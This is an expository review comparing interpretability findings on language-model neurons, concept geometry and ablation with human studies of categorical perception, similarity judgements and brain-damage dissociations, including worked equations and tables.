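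When they define human attention, Pichat and colleagues note that it is also limited, so concentrating on one thing leaves less for others. An artificial neuron has no fixed total to divide among its weights. A transformer's attention heads are more like people in this respect, since the weights each head gives to the available positions add up to 1. Phasing has the weakest human counterpart. Pichat and colleagues mention synchronised brain activity as a partial analogy, but that involves cells firing in time with one another, whereas an artificial neuron outputs a single number for each token.

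In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat and colleagues express this account geometrically by defining a neuron as a vector space whose dimensions are the sub-categories from earlier neurons. In the example of weapons and kitchen utensils, each token would be a point with two coordinates. This reasonably describes the neuron's inputs, but its output is a single number. Activations of 2.5 and 0 in the two precursors give the same weighted sum as 0 and 3, namely 1.5, so this neuron's output alone doesn't give later layers enough information to distinguish a weapon from a utensil.

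### Circuit tracing

Other researchers have also developed ways to check how one layer's representations produce the next layer's. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for a model's MLP layers that uses sparse features in place of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling at the values the model used. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, and they can draw a graph of these effects. The graph also shows the direct effects of the token embeddings and how much of the model's calculation the substitute fails to reproduce.

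The paper also considers connections that hold across all prompts, which it calls virtual weights. These are much like OpenAI's connection weights between neurons, and they turn out to be misleading on their own. Because all the features share one residual stream, two features can have a large virtual weight between them although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the weights using recorded activations. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, one of their corrected versions is

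$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens in context. If the two features are never active at the same time, the corrected weight is zero. Applied to neurons, the same correction would help with the problem of "mortar", because it depends on activations at the same occurrence and not on averages for the word.

The graphs are hypotheses about the original model, and the researchers test them by intervening in it. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas contributing to features for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered Sacramento.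 A different result would have counted against the proposed link, and the correlations between core tokens have had no such test.

The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute may also reach the same output as the model through different steps, and because the method fixes the attention patterns, it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. In a July 2025 follow-up, Anthropic began to trace which features cause a head to attend to a particular position.

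This kind of tracing also works on neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues applied it to the same task of naming a state's capital from one of its cities. They found small groups of neurons that carried out intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

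## Category boundaries and similarity judgements compared with human data

Some researchers, unlike Pichat's group, start from an effect that psychologists have measured in people and look for it in a model. They look either in the model's internal vectors or in its answers, and the two kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

### Categorical perception in speech

People often tell two things apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them, even if the physical difference is no larger. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Alvin Liberman and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1957 with a series of artificial syllables whose opening consonant changed in small, equal steps from *b* through *d* to *g*.

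In one task, listeners named the consonant, and their answers switched abruptly at certain points in the series. In the other, they heard two different syllables, A and B, then one of them again, and said which one it matched. They did best when A and B lay on opposite sides of a switching point, and much worse when they would have named the same consonant for both.

Liberman and colleagues also calculated how well listeners would do if they kept nothing in memory except the letter. With two categories, the probability of a correct match is

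$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B)^2$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the listener hears A and B as, say, *b*. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the listener should be right 82 per cent of the time. If they are 0.95 and 0.90, the listener is almost guessing. Real listeners did somewhat better than this, so they heard some of the differences within a category, but their best scores came where the formula predicted.

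Researchers still dispute how strong categorical perception is. In 2022 the psychologist Bob McMurray called it a myth, at least for speech. He argued that listeners are sensitive to differences within a category and that many supposed demonstrations fail a strict test, which requires people to tell sounds apart better than their labels alone predict.

Psychologists also disagree about what causes the effect. One explanation is that it comes from learning the categories. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and in a 2007 experiment Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the words for them differed, while English speakers showed no such advantage. Another is that the signal, or the way the senses register it, already has a break at the boundary. These explanations are hard to separate in people because nobody can inspect the representation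 directly.

### Numbers that gain a digit

In the preprint *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026), an independent researcher, looked for an effect like categorical perception where numbers gain a digit, between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. He tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters and registered his hypotheses in advance.

He put each number from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", recorded the model's vectors at every layer and averaged them over four sentences. He then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every pair of numbers, and compared two formulas for predicting the order of these distances. The first depends only on size:

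$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j|$$

On this scale, 5 and 10 are as far apart as 10 and 20. The second formula adds 1 to the distance when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Two numbers on the same side are at most 0.81 apart, so the second formula predicts that every pair that crosses the boundary is further apart than every pair that doesn't.

The table shows how much the bonus raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured distances, averaged over the layers in Cacioli's main analysis. It also shows whether the model uses more tokens for 10 than for 9, and for 100 than for 99.

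| Model | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | More tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), instruction-trained | 0.023 | 0.319 | No |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), base version | 0.032 | 0.305 | No |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.060 | 0.268 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.063 | 0.279 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.035 | 0.162 | Yes |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | Yes |

The boundary formula fitted better in all these layers of all six models. The gains at 10 were small because the formula based on size already did well, with best correlations between 0.60 and 0.93. The gains at 100 were 4 to 14 times as large. When Cacioli put an imaginary boundary at 15, the bonus made the fit worse, so adding a boundary doesn't always help. An imaginary boundary at 150 improved the fit slightly, by 0.012 to 0.042.

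In Liberman's speech experiment, the sound changed by the same amount at every step, so a jump in performance had to come from the listener. Between 9 and 10, the written number also goes from one character to two, so a jump there could come from the input instead.

Cacioli accepts this and concludes that the format of the input is enough to produce the geometry of categorical perception, without any knowledge of the category. His evidence is a comparison with temperatures, where "hot" and "cold" are different words but 21 and 23 look alike on the page. A boundary at about 22 degrees made the fit worse in all six models. He concedes that "hot" and "cold" are vague. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, so their written form changed elsewhere in the range, which could hide a weak effect at 22.

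He also taught the models an order for 17 nonsense words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", by stating it before each sentence. A boundary within that order improved the fit by only 0.004 to 0.017. But this comparison may not be fair, because the predicted distances between nonsense words ran from 1 to 16 places, and if the bonus was still 1, it hardly changed the ranking of those distances.

Cacioli suggests that the effect is stronger where the model also needs an extra token. The table gives little support for this. Llama 3 represents 99 and 100 as one token each, yet its gains at 100 are larger than those of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Writing the numbers as words would be a better test, because "nine" and "ten" don't differ in their number of digits. If the boundary still appeared, it would be harder to attribute to how the numbers are written.

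### Geometry without much function

The results so far come from the models' internals. Cacioli also put questions to the models, and there the parallel with people is weaker. He asked six models which of two numbers was larger. Four answered almost perfectly and two were at chance, so accuracy couldn't show a peak at the boundary, and he couldn't run the discrimination test used to establish the effect in humans. Instead, he measured the models' confidence as the gap between the scores of the two possible answers. For pairs the same distance apart, five of the six models were slightly more confident when the pair crossed the boundary.

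When Cacioli asked the models whether numbers had one digit or two, only Gemma switched its answer at 10. Qwen switched between 11 and 12, and the others showed no usable switch. He concludes that a model can have the geometry of a category without being able to report the category. He may be right, but some of the failures seem to come from trouble with the question. Mistral, for instance, mostly chose options by their position in the list, regardless of the number.

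In his last experiment, which used only the instruction-trained Llama 3, he tested whether the geometry affects the model's decisions. He found the direction that best separates numbers below 10 from the rest, pushed the model's vectors along it one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's confidence changed when it compared two numbers. For comparison, he also pushed the vectors equally far in random directions.

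| Layer | Change from category direction | Change from random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The push had large effects in the early layers and almost none in the later ones, where the boundary is clearest. It raised confidence at layer 5 but lowered it at layer 8. Cacioli infers that the layer with the clearest geometry isn't the one that has the most effect on the model's output.

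Random pushes also had less effect in later layers, so part of the decline applies to any push of that kind, perhaps because the vectors have grown or because the model has already extracted the information it needs. In the raw changes, the category direction loses nearly all of its effect, but relative to random directions (last column) it loses about half to five-sixths. The dissociation is therefore still present but weaker than the raw changes suggest, and the evidence comes from one model.

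### Categories as shapes

Categories could affect a model's vectors in ways other than creating boundaries. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that whole systems of categories form regular shapes. They studied the model's output vectors, one per token, which the model compares with its final internal vector to calculate how likely each token is to come next. They first whitened these vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a single vector for "animal" from the tokens for animals, and did the same for "mammal", "bird" and so on.

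On their account, a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile forms a polytope, a solid with flat faces and one alternative at each corner. Four alternatives make a pyramid with a triangular base. Hierarchy appears as a right angle:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

Suppose the vector for "animal" is $(3, 0, 0)$, for "mammal" $(3, 2, 0)$ and for "bird" $(3, 0, 2)$. Going from "animal" to "mammal" adds $(0, 2, 0)$, and going from "mammal" to "bird" adds $(0, -2, 2)$. Both changes are perpendicular to the vector for "animal". So a model could make words for mammals more likely to come next, and words for birds less likely, without changing how likely it is that the next word is for an animal.

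In Park and colleagues' theory, every animal token has the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and every other token has a dot product of zero. This matches the classical view of categories, in which boundaries are sharp and no member is better than another, and it is hard to reconcile with Pichat's graded membership. The dot products of real tokens scatter around the predicted values. Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They had no data on how people judge these categories, so they compared the models with WordNet's human-made classification.

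*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that almost any set of words would give the same shapes. The paper repeats the analysis with categories of random, unrelated words and again finds right angles and polytopes. It also finds them in untrained vectors. Joy and sadness were roughly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Whitening is part of the reason. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, and whitening has given them the perpendicular vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. If we put all three in an invented category, and use their average, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, as its vector, the dot product of the average with the first token is $\tfrac13$, and with itself it is also $\tfrac13$. The difference between token and category is therefore perpendicular to the category, whatever the words mean. A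 real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular, but in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions random directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

Park and colleagues accepted that their first experiments lacked baselines and added some. Shuffling the vectors among the words still gave right angles as long as the words for the subcategory were also among the words for the parent, which supports the critics. But when they estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared from the shuffled data and remained in the real model. This is a good reply for hierarchy but a weaker one for the polytopes, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a pyramid.

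*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the original method works only for single-token concepts, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players. The paper studies multi-token concepts in the model's intermediate layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to which words appear together in text. If that is correct, the geometry may reflect how people write about animals, and the model need not sort animals the way people do.

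### Comparing two systems by their similarities

Nobody knows how the numbers in a model's vectors, which may run to thousands, correspond to the billions of cells in a person's brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in the other. Cacioli's test was a version of RSA that used a formula in place of the second system.

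Suppose people compare an apple, a pear and a hammer in pairs, rating how different the two items are on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model represents the three items as $(3, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 2)$. The first step is to work out the distance between every pair, separately for the people and for the model.

| Pair | People's rating | Model's cosine distance | Rank for people | Rank for model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
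| Apple and pear | 2 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Pear and hammer | 8 | 0.29 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple and hammer | 9 | 0.68 | 3 | 3 |

The second step is to correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank, because a rating of 8 and a cosine distance of 0.29 aren't on the same scale. Here the ranks agree, so the correlation is 1. If people had judged the hammer to be less like the pear than like the apple, the last two ranks would swap and the correlation would drop to 0.5.

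The third step is to estimate how often chance would produce an equally good match. Three pairs can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six. With 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs, researchers shuffle the item labels in one system thousands of times and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one.

This procedure does not depend on what the individual numbers in a vector stand for. Rotating the model's space or swapping its two dimensions would leave the distances unchanged. This makes RSA widely applicable, but it also means that RSA on a whole layer gives no information about any single neuron in it.

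### Objects and the odd one out

Rating the similarity of pairs of objects is slow, and people use the rating scale differently. A popular alternative is to show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the hammer from an apple, a pear and a hammer has judged the apple and the pear to be the most similar pair.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues gave this task to language models and to multimodal models, which can also process images. They collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 natural objects. These covered less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so the team then looked for a compact description that could predict judgements on the rest.

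The usual method gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and adjusts them until they predict the choices. If $\mathbf{x}_i$, $\mathbf{x}_j$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the lists for three objects, the probability that $k$ is the odd one out is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_j} + e^{\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_k} + e^{\mathbf{x}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}_k}}$$

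With the vectors from the last example, the dot products are 8 for apple and pear, 4 for pear and hammer, and 2 for apple and hammer. The hammer should therefore be the odd one out 98 per cent of the time. A penalty keeps most of the numbers in the vectors at zero, which tends to make each dimension stand for something people can name.

Du and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions. They report that these were interpretable and that the objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people. They had good human data for comparison. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses an earlier description of the same number of objects, also with 66 dimensions, derived from 4.7 million human choices. Its dimensions include "red", "round" and "animal-related". The number of dimensions retained depends partly on settings the researchers choose, such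 as the size of the penalty, so the matching totals aren't in themselves evidence of similarity.

The team also compared the models' dimensions with brain activity and found strong alignment in areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies and places. Any description that separates faces, bodies and places should predict activity in these areas fairly well, so this alignment is better evidence that models and people share broad categories than that they share finer distinctions. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reports that multimodal models matched people's choices more consistently than the other models did.

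More important for Pichat's analogy, the "representations" in the title are the researchers' summary of a very large set of answers, with 66 numbers per object, and not something found inside the models. A model could give human-like answers because it organises objects as people do, or because it was trained on a great deal of what people write about them, and the answers alone don't show which.

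*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human norms for about 4,400 words. The models' answers were close to people's for properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not for those that do.

Other studies compute similarity from a network's internal activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* used activations from a vision network's second-to-last layer to compute 20 million odd-one-out choices. For each set of three images, it treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar and the third image as the odd one out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly used vectors from language models as they inferred which concept was meant, and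 reports that these vectors predict human judgements and align with brain activity. These results bear more directly on how a network represents categories, though still at the level of whole layers.

### The same distances for different reasons

A high correlation in RSA is easy to over-interpret. If a set of photographs shows animals on grass and tools on a white table, a person who sorts them by kind and a network that responds only to the background will produce nearly the same distances, with every animal close to every other animal and far from every tool. Marin Dujmović and colleagues have warned that comparisons between networks and brains are open to this error, because many properties occur together in most collections of pictures. Cacioli's numbers have the same problem, since two-digit numbers always look longer on the page than one-digit numbers.

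Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, raise a different problem, which would remain even if the items were perfectly chosen. They describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input perfectly. A weighted sum was enough to detect the easy feature, while the hard one needed several steps. Both had the same role in the layer just before the output, yet the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

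A small calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how this affects RSA. It uses four items that cover every combination of the two features. The system represents the easy feature as $\pm\sqrt{10}$ and the hard one as $\pm 1$, so the easy one has ten times the variance. The table compares the distances between items in this system with those in two other systems that each represent only one of the features.

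| The two items differ in | System with both features | System with the easy one only | System with the hard one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Hard feature | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both features | 6.6 | 6.3 | 2 |

The first system's distances correlate at almost exactly 1 with those of the easy system and at about −0.45 with those of the hard one. If both features had the same variance, both correlations would be 0.5. Someone who saw only the correlations would conclude that the first system ignores the hard feature, though it encodes that feature as reliably as the easy one.

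Lampinen and colleagues show the same pattern in trained networks. A network trained on both easy and hard tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on easy tasks and very different from those trained only on hard ones. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs, so the networks with the most similar vectors were not the ones that computed the most similar things.

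They trace the bias to two main causes. One is that networks usually learn easy features before hard ones, and what a network learns first takes up more of its representational space. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can draw its internal boundaries in different places. Each arrangement produces different distances between representations, so two networks that solve the same problem can still look unalike.

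Single units also showed the bias. Most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one. If GPT-2 XL's neurons are like these units, a neuron's core tokens could reveal only its simplest property, such as a spelling pattern, and not a subtler one that later layers also use.

### What defenders of the method say

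One reply is that RSA works best for comparing rival explanations, and that a single correlation was never meant to establish how a system works. A researcher who suspects that backgrounds explain a match can photograph animals on tables and tools on grass, then test whether category or background still predicts the distances. Cacioli made this kind of comparison by testing two formulas on the same data and placing imaginary boundaries where he expected no effect. This answers the objection about confounded items if researchers have thought of the right confound.

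Lampinen and colleagues defend part of what RSA finds. The easy features do influence what the network does, and a network that has learned both tasks resembles one that has learned only the easy task because the two share some computation. One can also argue that "bias" is the wrong word, since a strongly represented feature takes a larger perturbation to change. So a match between a model and people is evidence that they share something, but poor evidence that they share everything, or even the most important things.

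Some defenders are encouraged that separately trained networks, and networks and brains, often have similar distances. Perhaps only a few ways of representing the world are both learnable and efficient enough to compute with. Lampinen and colleagues consider this plausible, but note that the systems may instead have all converged on the easiest features and differ in the rest. The correlations alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

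A different measure of distance is unlikely to help much. Similar biases appeared when the researchers used cosine similarity, and giving every direction equal weight would let noise dominate the analysis. In 2022, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love proposed a stricter test, which a match in distances alone wouldn't be enough to pass. They converted recordings of people's brain activity into the format of a layer in a vision network, fed them in at that layer, and checked whether the rest of the network could use them.

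Intervening in a network is a stricter test still, because it can show that a feature affects behaviour. But researchers usually choose what to change by looking for strong patterns in the activations, so they are likely to miss features that the network uses but represents weakly. Changing one feature strongly can also mask the effects of others that contribute to the same behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what the system does, then checking whether the features found so far account for all of it.

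## Removing neurons to test what they do

Ablation means switching off part of a neural network and measuring what changes. It resembles the way clinical neuropsychologists learn from brain damage, except that researchers can choose exactly which part to remove and can put it back.

### Inferring function from brain damage

Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, described four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both temporal lobes of their brains. All four seemed to know much less about living things and food than about objects. Two of them, a student (J.B.R.) and a naval officer (S.B.Y.), spoke fluently enough for detailed testing. They tried to name or describe 48 pictures of animals and plants and 48 pictures of objects, and then to define the names. The table gives the percentage they got right.

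| Patient | Living things, pictures | Objects, pictures | Living things, names | Objects, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.B.R. | 6 | 90 | 8 | 79 |
| S.B.Y. | 0 | 75 | 0 | 52 |

J.B.R. could define a briefcase, but all he could say about an ostrich was "unusual". He could also mime an action for 65 per cent of objects but only 20 per cent of foods, so trouble with speaking doesn't explain the gap. Familiarity doesn't explain it either, because S.B.Y. identified 60 per cent of objects but only 13 per cent of animals from drawings that had standard familiarity ratings.

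Psychologists call this pattern a single dissociation, in which a person loses one ability but largely keeps another. It is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare a single dissociation to a damaged knee that stops someone running but not walking. Both need the knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, living things may be harder to tell apart than objects.

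A patient with the opposite loss would answer this objection, and the two patients together would form a double dissociation. Warrington and Shallice cite several such cases, including one from 1946 and one that Warrington had measured with Rosaleen McCarthy in 1983. But Bullinaria points out in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that a single system can still produce opposite patterns. For example, a mildly injured patient might score 90 on animals and 70 on tools, while a severely injured one scores 20 and 40. The first is better with animals than with tools, and the second is better with tools than with animals. But the first outscores the second on both tests, so the two may differ only in how much of one shared resource they have lost. To rule this out, each patient has to outscore the other on one of the tests.

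Even then, several things must be true before a double dissociation shows that two abilities depend on separate parts. The patients' minds must have worked the same way before the illness. The damage must have removed something without causing the rest to reorganise, and the tests must differ only in the ability they measure. Opposite losses must also be unlikely in a system without separate parts for the two abilities.

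Even if all this holds, each part need not be devoted to a category. When J.B.R. was also asked to define 12 words from each of 26 categories, he could define 10 body parts, although bodies are living things, but only two musical instruments and one precious stone. One explanation is that he had lost knowledge of how things look, which matters more for telling animals or gems apart than for tools, which people distinguish by use. *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* presents a network in which damage to types of features can look like the loss of a category. Malharin and colleagues note that some patients don't fit this theory either. But the possibility matters for artificial neurons, because a neuron whose removal impairs performance on one category may represent a property common in that category rather than the category itself.

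### Double dissociations without separate modules

In *Double dissociation without modularity*, the psychologist David Plaut (1995) challenged the premise that damage is unlikely to cause opposite losses unless the abilities depend on separate parts. He damaged a network that had learned to read words through their meanings. It passed a word's letters through an intermediate layer to units for features of meaning. A loop of "clean-up" connections then moved the rough pattern of features towards a meaning the network had learned. The network used the same connections to read concrete words, such as "cup", and abstract words, such as "loan".

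Plaut removed connections at random. As Malharin and colleagues describe the results, damage near the letter input mostly harmed abstract words, and damage to the clean-up loop mostly harmed concrete words. But damage in either place sometimes had the opposite effect, depending on which connections were removed. Someone who saw only two of these damaged networks could find a double dissociation and infer that the network had one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. Plaut therefore warned against drawing conclusions from single patients.

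Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network without the intermediate layer. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from letters to meaning. Most of these 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units disproportionately harmed only concrete words, so even this network had some division of labour.

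Bullinaria argues that Plaut's result differs from his own mainly in terminology. He holds that a fully distributed system produces only single dissociations, once one excludes accidents of small networks. One could also describe the layers of Plaut's network as modules, although they aren't modules for kinds of word. Chater takes a middle position, arguing that a double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation is useful if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it.

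### What removing a neuron should do

In a language model, researchers know exactly what they have removed and don't have to infer where the damage is. To remove a neuron, they replace its activation $a$ with a constant $c$, usually zero or the neuron's average. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the neuron's outgoing weights, the layer's contribution to the residual stream changes by

$$\Delta\mathbf{m} = (c - a)\,\mathbf{v}$$

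They then measure the damage as the rise in the model's loss on the correct next token:

$$\Delta L = \ln p_{\text{intact}} - \ln p_{\text{removed}}$$

If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.20 to 0.18, for example, the loss rises by about 0.105 nats. A nat is the equivalent of a bit for natural logarithms.

If a neuron's category is defined only by what activates it, we can't predict what damage removing the neuron will do, because it could respond to every weapon in a text without the rest of the model using its output. But Pichat and colleagues also hold that neurons' categories exist to help predict the next token. If so, removing a neuron should raise the loss more on the tokens that follow its core tokens than on other tokens.

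Redundancy among neurons can hide what each one contributes. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to a sum, and a later neuron responds whenever the sum is at least 3. Removing any one of the three leaves 4, so the later neuron still responds and each seems unnecessary. Removing any two leaves 2, and the later neuron stops responding.

In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they switched off one layer of attention heads in a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent and attributes this to such self-repair, although redundancy could also explain it. A model's weights don't change after an ablation, so any compensation happens while the model processes the text, whereas patients may relearn a skill over months.

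Polysemantic neurons make even a clear effect hard to interpret. Neuron 113 in layer 1 responds to drinks, sweets and European places, and removing it might slightly harm the model's predictions about all three. Someone who tested only drinks would find an effect and might conclude that the neuron was specific to drinks.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Early ablation work cast doubt on the idea that the most selective units are the most important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit in three image classifiers a selectivity score:

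$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, such as cats, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the loss on test images. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the resulting loss was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network, trained on photographs from ImageNet, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

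But Morcos and colleagues measured the loss over all classes together. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a unit made the network fail on every cat, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at each class separately and found that some units were important for particular classes. The units were also more specialised than random directions in the same space, although the difference was small for overall accuracy.

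Later research complicated this reply. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews evidence that removing a selective unit can reduce accuracy on one class but improve it on others, which hides the loss in the overall score. It also reviews evidence that the harmed class isn't always the one the unit responds to most strongly. A unit's strongest response can therefore be a poor guide to what the network uses it for. This is a problem for Pichat's group, which identifies a neuron's category from the tokens that activate it most.

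### Removing groups of units from language models

In older language models, performance could depend heavily on a single unit. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) examined a recurrent network trained on Italian, which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The network had to make a verb agree in number with its subject when a noun of the opposite number came between them. For plural subjects, removing one of its 1,300 units lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.75.

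Most ablation studies of transformers remove many units at once. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) borrows most directly from neuroscience. Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity when people read sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 such strings, each 12 words long, and ranked the models' units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. They then set the top 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 per cent to zero and tested ten models on grammar and language understanding. As a control, they removed the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, using three random sets per model.

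Removing 0.125 per cent of the units caused a large drop in performance, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. After losing 1 per cent, Llama 3.1 continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O An O of", whereas it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing the same number of random units.

GPT-2 XL was one of the ten models. These units are the 1,600 entries of its residual stream after each of its 48 layers, not the neurons that Pichat's group studies. There are 76,800 of them, so 0.125 per cent is 96 units. Setting an entry to zero erases everything that the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons have added to it up to that layer. The result therefore shows that a few entries matter a great deal for language, not that individual neurons do.

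*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also objects to setting units to zero. If a unit normally has a very large value, zero is far outside the range the rest of the model has learned to handle, and the model may fail regardless of what the unit represents. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have found units with extreme values rather than a language network. Their random control doesn't exclude this, because a small random sample will rarely include the few extreme units. Random units with equally large activations would be a better comparison.

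They also looked for units specialised for difficult reasoning, which they found in only three of ten models, and for understanding other people's beliefs, which they found in only four. They acknowledge that the models don't show the separation between language and other abilities found in people. A person with damaged language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a model without its language units can't process the question, so there is no unimpaired task to demonstrate even a single dissociation.

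Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 67 points of English grammar in seven models. In an earlier version of their paper, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 1 per cent of units most responsive to a point of grammar reduced performance on it by an average of 7.6 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. The drop was 20.9 per cent in Gemma and 12.7 per cent in Mistral, but much smaller in the other models. Removing the units did not reduce performance significantly more on points of grammar that activated the same units more consistently from sentence to sentence so, as in the image classifiers, a reliable response did not predict importance.

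*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) predicted in advance that removing the units most involved in reasoning about beliefs would harm a model's interpretation of indirect language but not its basic grammar. After testing 20 models, it reports that these units did generally contribute to interpreting indirect language. For comparison, the study removed the least active units. This is a weaker test than removing random units, because units that hardly respond probably do little.

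The nearest evidence for the kind of neuron that Pichat's group studies concerns parts of speech. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs, about 1.1 per cent of the model's 458,752. Disabling these neurons changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. This is strong evidence that the neurons matter for grammar as a group. But a change of category isn't always an error, since either an adjective or a noun can follow "the". The result is also an average over all categories, so it can't show whether neurons linked to nouns matter more for nouns than for verbs.

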